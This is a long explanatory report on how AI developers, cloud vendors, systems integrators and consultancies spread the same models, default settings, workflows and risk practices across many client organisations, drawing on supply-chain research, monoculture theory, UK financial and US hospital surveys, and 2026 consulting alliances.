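# How Consultancies and Software Vendors Make AI Deployment Alike Across Organisations

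## Who stands between AI developers and the organisations that use AI?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank, a hospital or a city council usually gets AI inside software it already pays for, or hires an outside firm to choose and install a system. The firms that sell, install and advise on AI are intermediaries between the company that trains a model and the organisation that uses it. One intermediary may serve hundreds of clients, so its choices about models, settings and safety checks recur across organisations that have no contact with one another. Both good practice and mistakes can spread easily this way, and a fault at one supplier can halt work at many of its clients at once.

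Dividing AI development among several organisations is fairly new. Early machine learning projects ran inside a single organisation, from collecting the data to testing the finished model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how, over about two decades, developers began to buy labelled data and then to adapt models that others had trained. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude spared businesses the expense of training a powerful model from scratch. Hopkins and colleagues see this as ordinary specialisation, not as harmful in itself. However, this division of work makes it harder to tell who is in charge of any given system.

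### One deployment from start to finish

A hypothetical insurer wants software to summarise the documents attached to a motor claim and recommend whether staff should pay the claim, query it or pass it to the fraud team.

A model developer, the company that trains the underlying language model, makes the first choices. Long before the insurer gets involved, the developer decides what text goes into training and what kinds of request the model will decline. Only the developer can alter the model itself, and it can release a new version and withdraw the old one on its own timetable.

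A cloud company hosts the model and rents out access. It decides which models to offer, how long to keep records, and which content filters run by default. It can change its defaults at any time, and customers can override them only where the company allows it.

A software company then builds the model into a claims product that it sells to, say, forty insurers. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions that accompany every request, and sets the score above which a claim is marked "recommend payment" on screen. Because it runs the product centrally, one update reaches all forty insurers overnight. The cloud company and the software company are both platform vendors, meaning they sell software or cloud services to many customers, with AI built in or available through them.

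The product still has no access to the insurer's policy records, so the insurer hires a systems integrator, a firm that connects software to a client's data and processes and often runs it afterwards. The integrator's engineers decide which records feed the model, which staff see the recommendation and when, and which of the vendor's defaults to keep. They may well start from the configuration they made for the last insurer. After the handover, the insurer can change these choices itself if it has people who understand them, but otherwise it has to pay the integrator to do so.

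A consultancy, which sells advice on strategy, operations or risk, drafts the insurer's rules for using the tool. Under these rules, a person must review every refusal above £5,000, the team must run 200 old claims through the system before launch, and someone must check a sample each month. The insurer's board adopts the rules and could change them at any time.

The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It decides which claims go through the system, its staff can overrule a recommendation, and it can switch the system off. However, it cannot change the model or stop the developer from changing it.

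Hopkins and colleagues define that last problem precisely. They draw the supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone builds from it. Let *v* be the claims product. Control over *v* is "dispersed" if some change to the components within *m* steps upstream would make it impossible to restore *v*'s earlier behaviour by redesigning *v*. Suppose a new model version misreads handwritten repair estimates. The software vendor may never recover the old accuracy by rewriting its instructions, in which case the only remedy is another model. Switching is expensive because developers adapt applications to one model's quirks. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe this form of lock-in in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They also observe that large corporate customers can put pressure on suppliers, so a national insurer might win a delay that a small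 one would not.

Knowledge thins out along the chain as well. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and not much beyond them. The insurer could buy a fraud detector from a second vendor, as an independent check on the first, and never learn that both products send their requests to the same model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a matching gap at the other end: users know best what they will do with a system, but may be ignorant of failures that someone further up has already found. No single entity, it concludes, controls the chain from one end to the other. (It also applies the word "deployer" to firms that adapt a model for others, so that one chain can hold several. On the narrower usage only the insurer qualifies, and laws draw the line in their own ways.)

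One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which extracted relationships between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, counts IBM among 36 major model providers. Yet IBM also rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and in August 2026 it was embedding OpenAI's models in the platform through which its consultants serve clients. On a score that ranks organisations by whether they mostly supply or mostly receive models, IBM is towards the receiving end, even though it makes its own. A firm in that position could advise the insurer, install the product and write the tests for it, which is convenient but means that the firm evaluates its own work.

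Firms that only give advice are easy to overlook in this literature. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) sorts roles under data, models, programs and infrastructure, and places integrators under the last two. The stakeholder study by Hopkins and colleagues has a category for intermediaries, which covers services such as data processing, fine-tuning, monitoring and deployment. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a consultancy whose whole contribution is a policy document. This seems a real omission, because many clients can end up with the same document, just as they can with the same model.

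### Four things that can become the same

When people say that organisations "use the same AI", they may mean any of four things.

| What is the same | In the claims example | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Forty insurers' requests go to one language model | The developer can alter it; the software vendor can replace it |
| The default settings | The payment score stays where the vendor put it | The vendor, for everyone; each insurer, where the product allows |
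| The workflow or template | Summary first, recommendation second, human decision third | The integrator or the insurer |
| The risk practice | The same policy, tests, review steps and contract clauses | The insurer, often with its consultancy |

Organisations can share a model without sharing its settings or rules. Two insurers might rent the same model, one to draft polite letters and the other to pick claims for investigation, and each might set it up differently. Firms that sell to end users often add their own instructions or "safe mode" to a core model, so products built on the same model may have different defaults. Organisations can also share controls when their models differ. If a cloud company puts one content filter in front of every model in its catalogue, a hospital and an insurer that use different models will run the same filter at the same strength.

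*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) covers a real case of separate models in a common workflow, through an interview with researchers who studied the records of the hiring vendor pymetrics. Every applicant plays the same fixed set of short games, including one that measures appetite for risk by having them pop balloons. The models that score the games are trained against each client's current employees in the role, and the researchers counted 42 models across the client firms. Even with separate models, rejections fell on the same applicants considerably more often than independent decisions would predict.

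The same interview shows why risk practice deserves its own row. Pymetrics had published audits that found no measurable bias, but those audits averaged over many positions, while US employment law applies to each position separately. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said buyers tend to take an audit at face value. Any employer that did so adopted the test's weakness along with the product. A consultancy that recommended one flawed test to clients of ten different vendors would spread the same weakness even if those clients shared no software.

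### From cornfields to algorithms

The worry about sameness comes from farming. In 1970 a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 16 percent of the US corn crop, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024); AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* says the disease ravaged 25 percent. Some 85 to 90 percent of that year's corn carried a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which saved seed companies the labour of removing tassels by hand, and a new strain of the fungus was exceptionally good at attacking plants with that trait. AgWeb quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who noted in the spring of 1970 that breeders were using many different inbred lines, but this variety was of little use because most of the seed shared the vulnerable trait. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* disputes the usual moral that the breeders blundered,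 and treats the epidemic, which lasted a single year, as bad luck after a sensible efficiency measure.

Computer scientists took up the biological argument in the 1990s. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) granted that identical machines behave consistently and cost less to maintain, but pointed out that a method for breaking into one works on every machine with the same configuration. They proposed varying details that no user would notice, and showed that padding a program's memory by random amounts defeated a known attack on Linux with negligible loss of speed in their tests. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the argument to Microsoft Windows. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that only different machines help against an attack that can reach the spares too. Their publisher, a trade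 association that had long warned about Microsoft's dominance, said that they had reached their conclusions independently. *Risks of Monoculture*, which asks how far the biological analogy holds, reports that the Blaster worm began spreading the month before *CyberInsecurity* appeared and infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in under a month.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied the idea to decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. They also argued that a common algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even in normal conditions, without a shock like a blight. Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against resting that case on a quick comparison with agriculture. Their treatment of hiring suggests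 one way the comparison fails, since a blight reduces the amount of corn, but the number of jobs stays the same when every employer adopts the same ranking of candidates.

### Concentration, monoculture, homogenization and correlated failure

*Concentration* is the degree to which a market depends on a few suppliers. A common measure is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, so two equal suppliers score 0.5 and a monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. Cen and colleagues calculate that number as about 28 among 1,204 companies with documented ties involving AI models. This is a rough estimate because they based shares on publicly reported relationships, not sales, and started their search from large model providers. They expect revenue figures to show even more concentration.

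*Algorithmic monoculture* describes what buyers of AI do. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when ten lenders use one credit model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that are merely similar in construction, for instance because their makers trained them on the same data. The wider sense is closer to how organisations actually buy AI, but it has no clear boundary, and an argument about the strict sense may not apply to it.

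*Outcome homogenization* is about the people on the receiving end. It means that the same individuals or groups get the same result from many decision-makers more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues measure it, for bad results, with a ratio:

*H* = (share of people whom every decision-maker rejects) ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the first decision-maker's rejection rate, *f*₂ the second's, and so on. A person whom every decision-maker rejects experiences systemic rejection. If four insurers each rejected 20 percent of applicants and decided independently, 0.2⁴ of applicants, or 16 in every 10,000, would be rejected by all four. If the actual figure is 200 in every 10,000, *H* is 200/16, or 12.5. A high ratio does not prove unfairness, since every insurer may have the same good reason to refuse some people.

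Monoculture and homogenization can each occur without the other. Prejudiced managers who have never used an algorithm can all reject the same applicants. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, two firms hire from the same ranking, but the runner-up still gets a job because the first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the next.

*Correlated failure* means that many organisations fail at the same time more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two insurers' claims tools each go down on one day in a hundred. If the causes are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If every outage comes from a cloud host they share, both will be down on one day in a hundred. Such an outage delays all claimants, but both systems could also run all year without an outage and refuse the same person every time.

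A concentrated market can therefore produce varied results. Suppose one vendor supplies every insurer in a country, but each insurer trains the product on its own past claims and sets its own payment score. One insurer may then pay a claim that another refuses. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues with two widely used models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, lend this some support. Building on a common model did not always make outcomes more alike, and the method of adaptation made a large difference. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal values, gave less similar outcomes than linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model.

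Organisations can make the same decisions without sharing a dominant supplier. If a hundred employers buy from a hundred software firms and every product rejects applicants without a degree, the same people are shut out of all hundred employers. A less clear-cut example is US college admissions, where colleges use algorithms to manage enrolment. Bommasani and colleagues cite Engler (2021), who counted between five and ten prominent vendors with markedly similar methods. Engler thought that some students might consistently do well and others consistently badly as a result, but inferred this from the vendors' methods and did not measure student outcomes.

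## How much AI reaches organisations through consultancies and software vendors?

A count of vendors, like Engler's for college admissions, does not show how many organisations rely on each one. Surveys and partnership announcements give a better idea. Organisations surveyed by statistics offices, regulators and health researchers get a large part of their AI from outside suppliers, though their answers mostly do not name the suppliers. AI developers and consultancies have also announced many partnerships since late 2025. These announcements name the firms but include hardly any figures on use.

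### Buying, commissioning and building

In 2021, 53 percent of the EU enterprises that used AI bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems, according to *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The share of enterprises using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, so the 53 percent figure probably leaves out well over half of the 2025 users.

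Later Eurostat data, summarised in Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, show that around 6 percent of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI software in 2024, and fewer than 2 percent developed AI in-house. Most manufacturers used no AI, but those that bought it outnumbered those that developed it by at least three to one. Figures from INE, Spain's statistics office, give about the same ratio. They also show that enterprises that contracted an outside provider to develop or modify a system were about half as common as those that bought off-the-shelf software.

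In these statistics, the closest category to hiring a systems integrator is contracting an outside provider. A consultancy that recommends a product and writes the rules for using it develops nothing, so its client would presumably answer "off-the-shelf". A firm whose programmers build a chatbot on a rented language model could answer "our own employees". Respondents also can't report AI they don't know about, and some of it arrives inside software they bought for another purpose. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), "embedded or 'hidden' models" were among the three AI risks that financial firms expected to grow most over three years.

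### Banks and insurers in the UK

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, published a new round of that survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 105 of them to the full questionnaire. Third parties had implemented 39 percent of the AI systems that these firms reported, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between rounds, so part of the rise may reflect who answered.

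Third parties implement a larger share of the most important systems than of systems overall. Firms rate each system's "materiality" on factors such as the number of customers it affects and its potential effect on the firm's finances. Third parties implemented 53 percent of high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only about 7 percent of all systems got the high rating (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Since third parties implemented 39 percent of all systems, these figures imply that about 9.5 percent of third-party systems are highly material (0.53 × 0.07 ÷ 0.39), compared with about 5.4 percent of the rest. In 2024 the two rates were almost the same.

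The share of AI uses implemented by third parties also varies widely between departments. In 2024, it was 65 percent in human resources and 64 percent in risk and compliance. The risk and compliance figure means that banks often buy the tools they use to check themselves.

All of these figures are shares of systems, not firms. Ten firms reported 43 percent of the systems in the 2026 round, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems each. A small insurer that buys every AI tool it uses therefore barely affects the average, and the typical firm's dependence on suppliers could be much higher or lower than 39 percent.

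Another reason to think 39 percent understates reliance on outside AI is that generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 percent of the reported systems. Even if every third-party system were generative, 17 percent of all systems would be generative but not counted as third-party. Few banks train their own large language models, so most of these systems presumably run on a model the bank rents from a developer. The bank then has its own workflow and settings but shares the model with the developer's other customers.

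Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for their internal ones. For third-party systems, 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms. A firm with a shallow understanding of a product will probably leave most of the defaults alone, but these answers don't show which settings anyone changed.

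The survey also gives some idea of how often firms use the same few suppliers. In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported. In 2024, when 118 firms responded, the top three providers of AI models had 44 percent, up from 18 percent in 2022. For the 2024 figures, the Bank of England asked each firm to name its top three providers of cloud services, models and data, and counted the names, so a firm's main model provider counted no more than one it rarely used.

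The sum of the squares of these shares, a measure of concentration, is also the chance that two relationships picked at random involve the same provider. With three providers holding 79 percent, that chance is lowest if the three are equal in size and all the others are tiny, at 3 × 0.263², or about 21 percent. It is highest if one of the three has nearly all of the 79 percent, at 0.79², or about 62 percent. The same calculation for models in 2024 gives a range of 6 to 19 percent. So two banks were quite likely to share a cloud provider and a good deal less likely to share a model developer, but both ranges are too wide to be much use. The model figures also date from when general-purpose "foundation" models made up only 17 percent of AI uses, and the spread of generative AI since then could have changed them a lot.

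### US hospitals and their records vendors

Companies that sell electronic health record systems to US hospitals have an advantage over other AI suppliers, because they can put a model into the screens that doctors and nurses already use.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent hospitals nationwide. The survey asked who had developed each hospital's AI tools, and hospitals could give more than one answer. Predictive AI estimates outcomes such as a patient's risk of sepsis, while generative AI writes text such as visit notes.

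| Who developed the tools | Hospitals using predictive AI | Hospitals using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The records vendor | 74% | 61% |
| Another outside developer | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

The bottom row probably overstates how much AI hospitals build themselves. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" AI mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for instance by writing its own prompts.

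The records vendor's share depends heavily on the task. Among hospitals that use AI to draft messages to patients through an online portal, 77 percent get the tool only from their records vendor. But 83 percent of those with a chatbot for patients, and 73 percent of those that use AI to help interpret medical images, get the tool only from other sources. Richwine and colleagues suggest that many generative tools can work without the structured data in the records system, which would leave more room for other sellers.

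At a rough guess, at least one US hospital in six drafts its portal messages with AI from the same vendor, Epic. About 42 percent of hospitals use AI for these messages, and 77 percent of those rely only on their records vendor for it, which is roughly a third of all hospitals (0.42 × 0.77). Epic supplies the records system at 53 percent of hospitals, so it would account for about half of that third if its customers are as likely as others to use their vendor's tool. They seem unlikely to be less so, since hospitals with Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt generative AI, after allowing for size, ownership and finances. Hospitals that share the product may still have set it up in different ways.

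A hospital can find out that a vendor's model suits it badly by testing the model on local patients. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the 2024 hospital survey included a question about what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been tested this way. The survey had separate questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* shows that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked accuracy for most or all of their models rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 percent, and 58.1 percent monitored models after launch.

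The hospitals checked their models more than one might expect of organisations that mostly buy them. Still, about three in ten did not check the accuracy of most of their models, and presumably relied on the vendor's claims. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and one might count a quick look at a few dozen charts as an evaluation while another might not.

### The sales alliances

Surveys of this kind contain little information about who advised the buyer or installed the product. The main evidence on this comes from AI developers' and consultancies' announcements about their own deals.

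On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. The four firms would help customers adopt Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence). OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) argues that companies are now held back by how they build and run agents, not by the intelligence of the models.

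According to the announcement, McKinsey and BCG help a client's leaders decide where to start, reorganise the business around the agents and persuade staff to use them. Accenture and Capgemini also give advice, and they connect Frontier to the client's data and systems. OpenAI's own engineers work alongside all four firms. So McKinsey and BCG act mainly as consultancies, and Accenture and Capgemini mainly as systems integrators, although McKinsey's own description of the alliance includes systems integration. Each firm is setting up a dedicated practice with OpenAI-certified staff, and in return gets technical support and some insight into OpenAI's plans.

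OpenAI then opened the scheme to many more firms. *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026) describes the OpenAI Partner Network, a three-tier programme due to start in July 2026 with $150 million of initial investment. One goal was to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Partners move up the tiers through sales, technical skill, joint selling with OpenAI and deployment experience. Colleen Kapase, who leads the programme, wanted specialist firms of 100 to 150 people as well as very large ones.

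IBM joined in August, with plans to create an OpenAI practice and certify thousands of consultants and engineers, according to Greiner (2026), in *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment*. IBM and OpenAI also intend to make products together for particular industries, including financial services, government, telecommunications and retail. These products may do more than the certification to make deployments alike, because a product for retailers is meant to suit many retailers with few changes, while a trained consultant can still build something different for each client.

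Accenture has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic describes the Accenture Anthropic Business Group as a dedicated practice built around its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff are to receive training on Claude. The two companies are developing products and services for finance, healthcare, life sciences and the public sector. They present the arrangement as a way for clients to avoid building AI capabilities from scratch, which encourages clients to adopt capabilities that other organisations already have.

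Anthropic's announcement also mentions that the company's share of the enterprise market grew from 24 to 40 percent. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, so it deserves some caution. A few very large customers can also account for much of a market, so the figure doesn't show what share of organisations use Anthropic's models.

### Developers that install their own models

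In 2026 the developers also began to compete with the consultancies. On 4 May Anthropic announced a new services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* that the venture has about $1.5 billion in committed capital and aims to put Anthropic's engineers and models into the core operations of mid-size businesses. OpenAI announced its own version, the OpenAI Deployment Company, a week later. Greiner notes that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have made similar moves, and quotes the analyst Mark Tauschek, who thinks Microsoft had an early advantage because it could quickly supply thousands of engineers to work inside clients' businesses.

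These ventures are more likely than the alliances to make AI deployment uniform. Accenture can install Claude for one client and an OpenAI model for the next, but a company that Anthropic set up to bring Claude to businesses has little reason to recommend anything else. According to Lichtenberg, the investors give the new firm a ready supply of clients among the hundreds of companies in their portfolios, and private equity owners were already pressing those companies' finance chiefs to adopt AI. One owner could therefore have the same firm install the same model at dozens of otherwise unrelated businesses. The announcement did not include the number of companies that had signed up.

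### Do the alliances make clients alike?

The figures of 300,000 consultants and 30,000 staff don't establish that a great many organisations are getting the same AI. Both were plans when the companies announced them, and a certificate shows only that someone passed a course. That person may then work on ten deployments in a year or none. When OpenAI announced the Frontier Alliances, only a limited set of customers could use Frontier. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) names Intuit, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the early customers.

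The same consultancies work for rival developers. Besides its Anthropic practice, Accenture had already promised in December 2025 to build the largest group of OpenAI-certified professionals of any partner, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. All four Frontier partners have close ties to established software companies such as Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, and Kahn notes that these companies are trying to sell their own agent platforms. Two Accenture clients may well end up with different models, but they could still get much the same workflow, since consultants who trained for one certificate may use the same methods with every client. The announcements don't show whether this happens.

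Tauschek expects enterprises to pick consulting firms that work with the AI vendor they already want. If he is right, the clients of a firm with a strong OpenAI practice would mostly use OpenAI's models even if its consultants never influenced their choice. Finding the same model at all of a consultancy's clients would therefore not prove that the consultancy led them to use it.

A common cloud provider is weak evidence of a common model as well. Anthropic advertises Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which offer other companies' models too. A bank and its competitor could both rent computing from Amazon while one uses Claude and the other does not. (Different models may nevertheless make some of the same errors, so a long menu of models is no guarantee of independence.)

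The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that some companies are using AI to take consulting work in-house or to bargain for lower fees. The Italian bank UniCredit cut its spending on external consultants by 24 percent in the first half of 2026. In a survey by the research firm Source Global, 55 percent of clients planned to use the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms more over the next year, down from 80 percent a year earlier. But the effect on total revenue is not yet visible. Source Global expected clients to spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, including $236 billion on implementation. The total was 8 percent more than in 2025.

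Some organisations that cut back on consultants still rely on other intermediaries. The appliance maker SharkNinja, which says it is spending less on consultants, worked with the software company Palantir on one project, and Amazon's cloud business is building it another tool. SAP is adding AI to its business software, which is notoriously laborious to install, so that some buyers can manage without advisers. These clients now depend more directly on a platform vendor. Without an integrator to adapt the product, they might keep more of its defaults, unless their own staff do that work, as Commerzbank's have in modernising its old IT systems.

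Two measurements would settle the matter. The first is how often two randomly chosen insurers that both use AI to sort claims run the same model, and how often both have left the same default in place. The second is whether two insurers that share an integrator are more alike than two similar insurers that hired different ones. If they are, the integrator is probably responsible for some of the likeness. Without the second comparison, it would be hard to separate an integrator's influence from that of regulation, or from the fact that all insurers do similar work.

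Answering these questions would take a record of each deployment that lists the task, the model, the product, the installer and the settings that the customer changed. Much of this information already exists. A vendor that runs its product centrally can usually see which customers have changed a default, and a developer with a partner programme has good reason to track which sales came through which partner. But none of the companies' announcements includes such figures, and no public source seems to bring them together. The UK survey gives the shares of the largest suppliers, the hospital survey records whether a tool came from the records vendor, and the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues shows who supplies whom but not on what scale. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority could probably make the most progress with little extra work, because they already ask firms to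 report their high-materiality systems. They would also need to ask which model each system runs on and who installed it.

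## How do intermediaries make their clients' AI practices alike?

Without records of that kind, nobody can yet compare one integrator's AI deployments with another's, but it is fairly clear how an intermediary could make its clients alike. Besides setting defaults and sending updates, intermediaries reuse their own designs and documents, train staff on particular products, and tell clients what similar organisations are doing. The best measurement of how much sharing an intermediary makes clients alike comes from accounting, where researchers have checked whether companies with the same auditor report more similar profits.

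### What a customer gets by doing nothing

Microsoft rents out models from OpenAI and other developers through a cloud service called Foundry, which includes its older Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft applies default safety settings to every model in Foundry except audio models. These settings cover hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm, protected material such as copyrighted text, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model reads.

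The filters apply a medium-severity threshold to every deployment by default, according to Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum who was helping a customer with a blocked request. The customer could create a filter with different thresholds and attach it to that one deployment. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* explained in 2024 that switching filters off required the company's approval and that only "managed" customers could apply. Microsoft was not taking on any more managed customers, so new customers could not switch the filters off.

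The model version has a default too. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023), Azure customers could "pin" a version or let the service install new ones automatically, which was the default on some deployments. Microsoft generally recommended automatic updates, except for embeddings (the lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meanings of texts), because a customer who has stored millions of them needs to choose when to switch. Pinned versions had retirement dates, so pinning only delayed a change.

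Data retention is harder for a customer to keep track of. Microsoft says that its content filters check text without storing it, but that a separate abuse-detection system may log some data when it detects misuse. In February 2025 a customer pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025) that Microsoft's privacy page no longer mentioned storing all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and asked which policy now applied. Any organisation that had copied the 30-day figure into its own privacy notice would have had the same question.

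An AI agent also needs permission to read files, send messages or make payments. These permissions depend on the customer's own systems, so a cloud company can't fully set them in advance. If two clients' agents have the same permissions, an integrator that used its usual list for both is a more likely cause than the cloud company.

There seem to be no public figures on how many customers change these settings. In Varshney's exchange, the customer looked into the filter after it got in the way, which suggests that customers change settings when they cause problems. People complain when a filter is so strict that it blocks legitimate work, but staff may never notice when a lenient one occasionally lets through something harmful. Filters that are too lenient therefore seem more likely to stay in place at many organisations.

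### Updates that reach every customer

A vendor can also change a default after customers have accepted it. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* announced DefaultV2, a new default filter policy that added protection against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and detection of protected text and code. In November 2024 Microsoft began using language models to look for abuse of the service, so that people would not have to review customers' prompts.

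Changes like these can help customers who would never have made them themselves. A small charity with a chatbot may not know what a jailbreak is but could still benefit from the new filter. A faulty update can also reach every customer this way, sometimes causing an outage.

However, the same update can affect organisations differently. In the earlier example, forty insurers use the same claims product. If a new model version scores every claim five points lower, an insurer that pays claims scoring above 60 will start to query those that used to score between 60 and 65, while one with a cut-off of 90 will start to query those that used to score between 90 and 95. If far more claims fall in the lower band, the first insurer will have a backlog by the end of the week and the second will barely notice the change. The update reaches all forty insurers on the same night, but its effects are most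 alike among those that kept the vendor's cut-off.

### Why integrators repeat themselves

An integrator that designs each deployment from scratch has to pay for the design every time. Suppose this costs £400,000 in staff time per client. Alternatively, the integrator could spend £600,000 on a template and then £100,000 on fitting it to each client. For *n* clients, the two approaches cost:

from scratch: 400,000 × *n*

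with a template: 600,000 + 100,000 × *n*

With two clients, the integrator spends the same with or without a template. With ten, it spends £4 million without one and £1.6 million with one. If each of the ten pays a fixed £450,000, the integrator's profit is £500,000 without a template and £2.9 million with one. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a design costs much more to make than to copy.

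Clients also have a reason to accept the template. The integrator could cut its price to £300,000 and still make £200,000 on each further client, while a rival without a template would lose money at that price. A client that wants a different review step has to pay for the extra work, and perhaps pay again whenever the integrator revises the template. The integrator has less incentive to reuse the template if it bills by the day, because it can bill only a quarter as much for a job that takes a quarter of the time, unless it can find more clients.

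Auditing firms have worked this way for decades. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) describes how the "Big 4" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) turn general accounting standards into in-house rules and build their methods into electronic templates for audit files. A firm with thousands of junior staff can't have each of them reason from first principles. Some finance chiefs told other researchers that they could once settle questions with their local audit partner, but that nearly everything now went to the firm's national office.

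AI guidance leaves similar gaps. An insurer can't tell from a principle such as "ensure appropriate human oversight" which claims a person should check. A consultancy has to turn the principle into a rule, such as having someone review every refusal above £5,000, and it decides more of the final practice when the principle is vaguer. It then has little reason to work out a new figure for the next insurer.

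### Certificates and partner status

An integrator that has trained its staff on one developer's platform has a reason to recommend it even to a client who would do slightly better with another. Suppose ten staff would need 15 working days to learn a rival platform. At £800 per person per day, the training would cost £120,000 before the project starts. Partner programmes that reward sales, as OpenAI's does, strengthen this incentive.

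Certification could also make the clients of competing integrators more alike. Accenture and Capgemini may not share their templates with each other, but staff at both can take OpenAI's course and learn the same recommended way to divide a job among several agents. Clients of both firms would then use the same workflow.

Nobody seems to have measured either effect. How strongly a developer steers its partners depends on referral fees, volume discounts and any duty to propose its product first, and these terms are mostly private. A course could also make deployments more varied if it taught consultants to use options they would otherwise ignore.

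### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Organisations may also copy each other when this saves no money. In their 1983 paper "The Iron Cage Revisited", the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike "institutional isomorphism" and attributed it to three kinds of pressure. *Coercive* pressure comes from society's expectations and from those an organisation depends on, such as regulators and funders. *Mimetic* pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful when nobody is sure what works. *Normative* pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job.

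DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants advise WNET, a public television station in New York. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how the station faced large cuts in government funding under the Reagan administration and wanted to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. WNET had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down structure, which made it look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread "a few organizational models throughout the land".

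A consultancy can tell clients what a regulator will expect, though it usually can't coerce them. Advisers who would be blamed for too little caution will probably recommend the strictest plausible reading, so clients who might have read the rule differently end up with the same controls. In some industries, the outside rules leave little to interpret. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes a carmaking organisation whose safety evidence must follow international automotive standards and a defence organisation whose choice of infrastructure depends on export regulations. Two carmakers could therefore have very similar procedures without sharing an adviser.

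Annual reports give some further evidence of outside pressure. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from UK-listed companies. In 2025, 57.8 percent of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 6.4 percent on AIM, its market for smaller companies. AIM has lighter governance rules, but its companies also have fewer people to write about such risks, so the rules probably account for only part of the gap.

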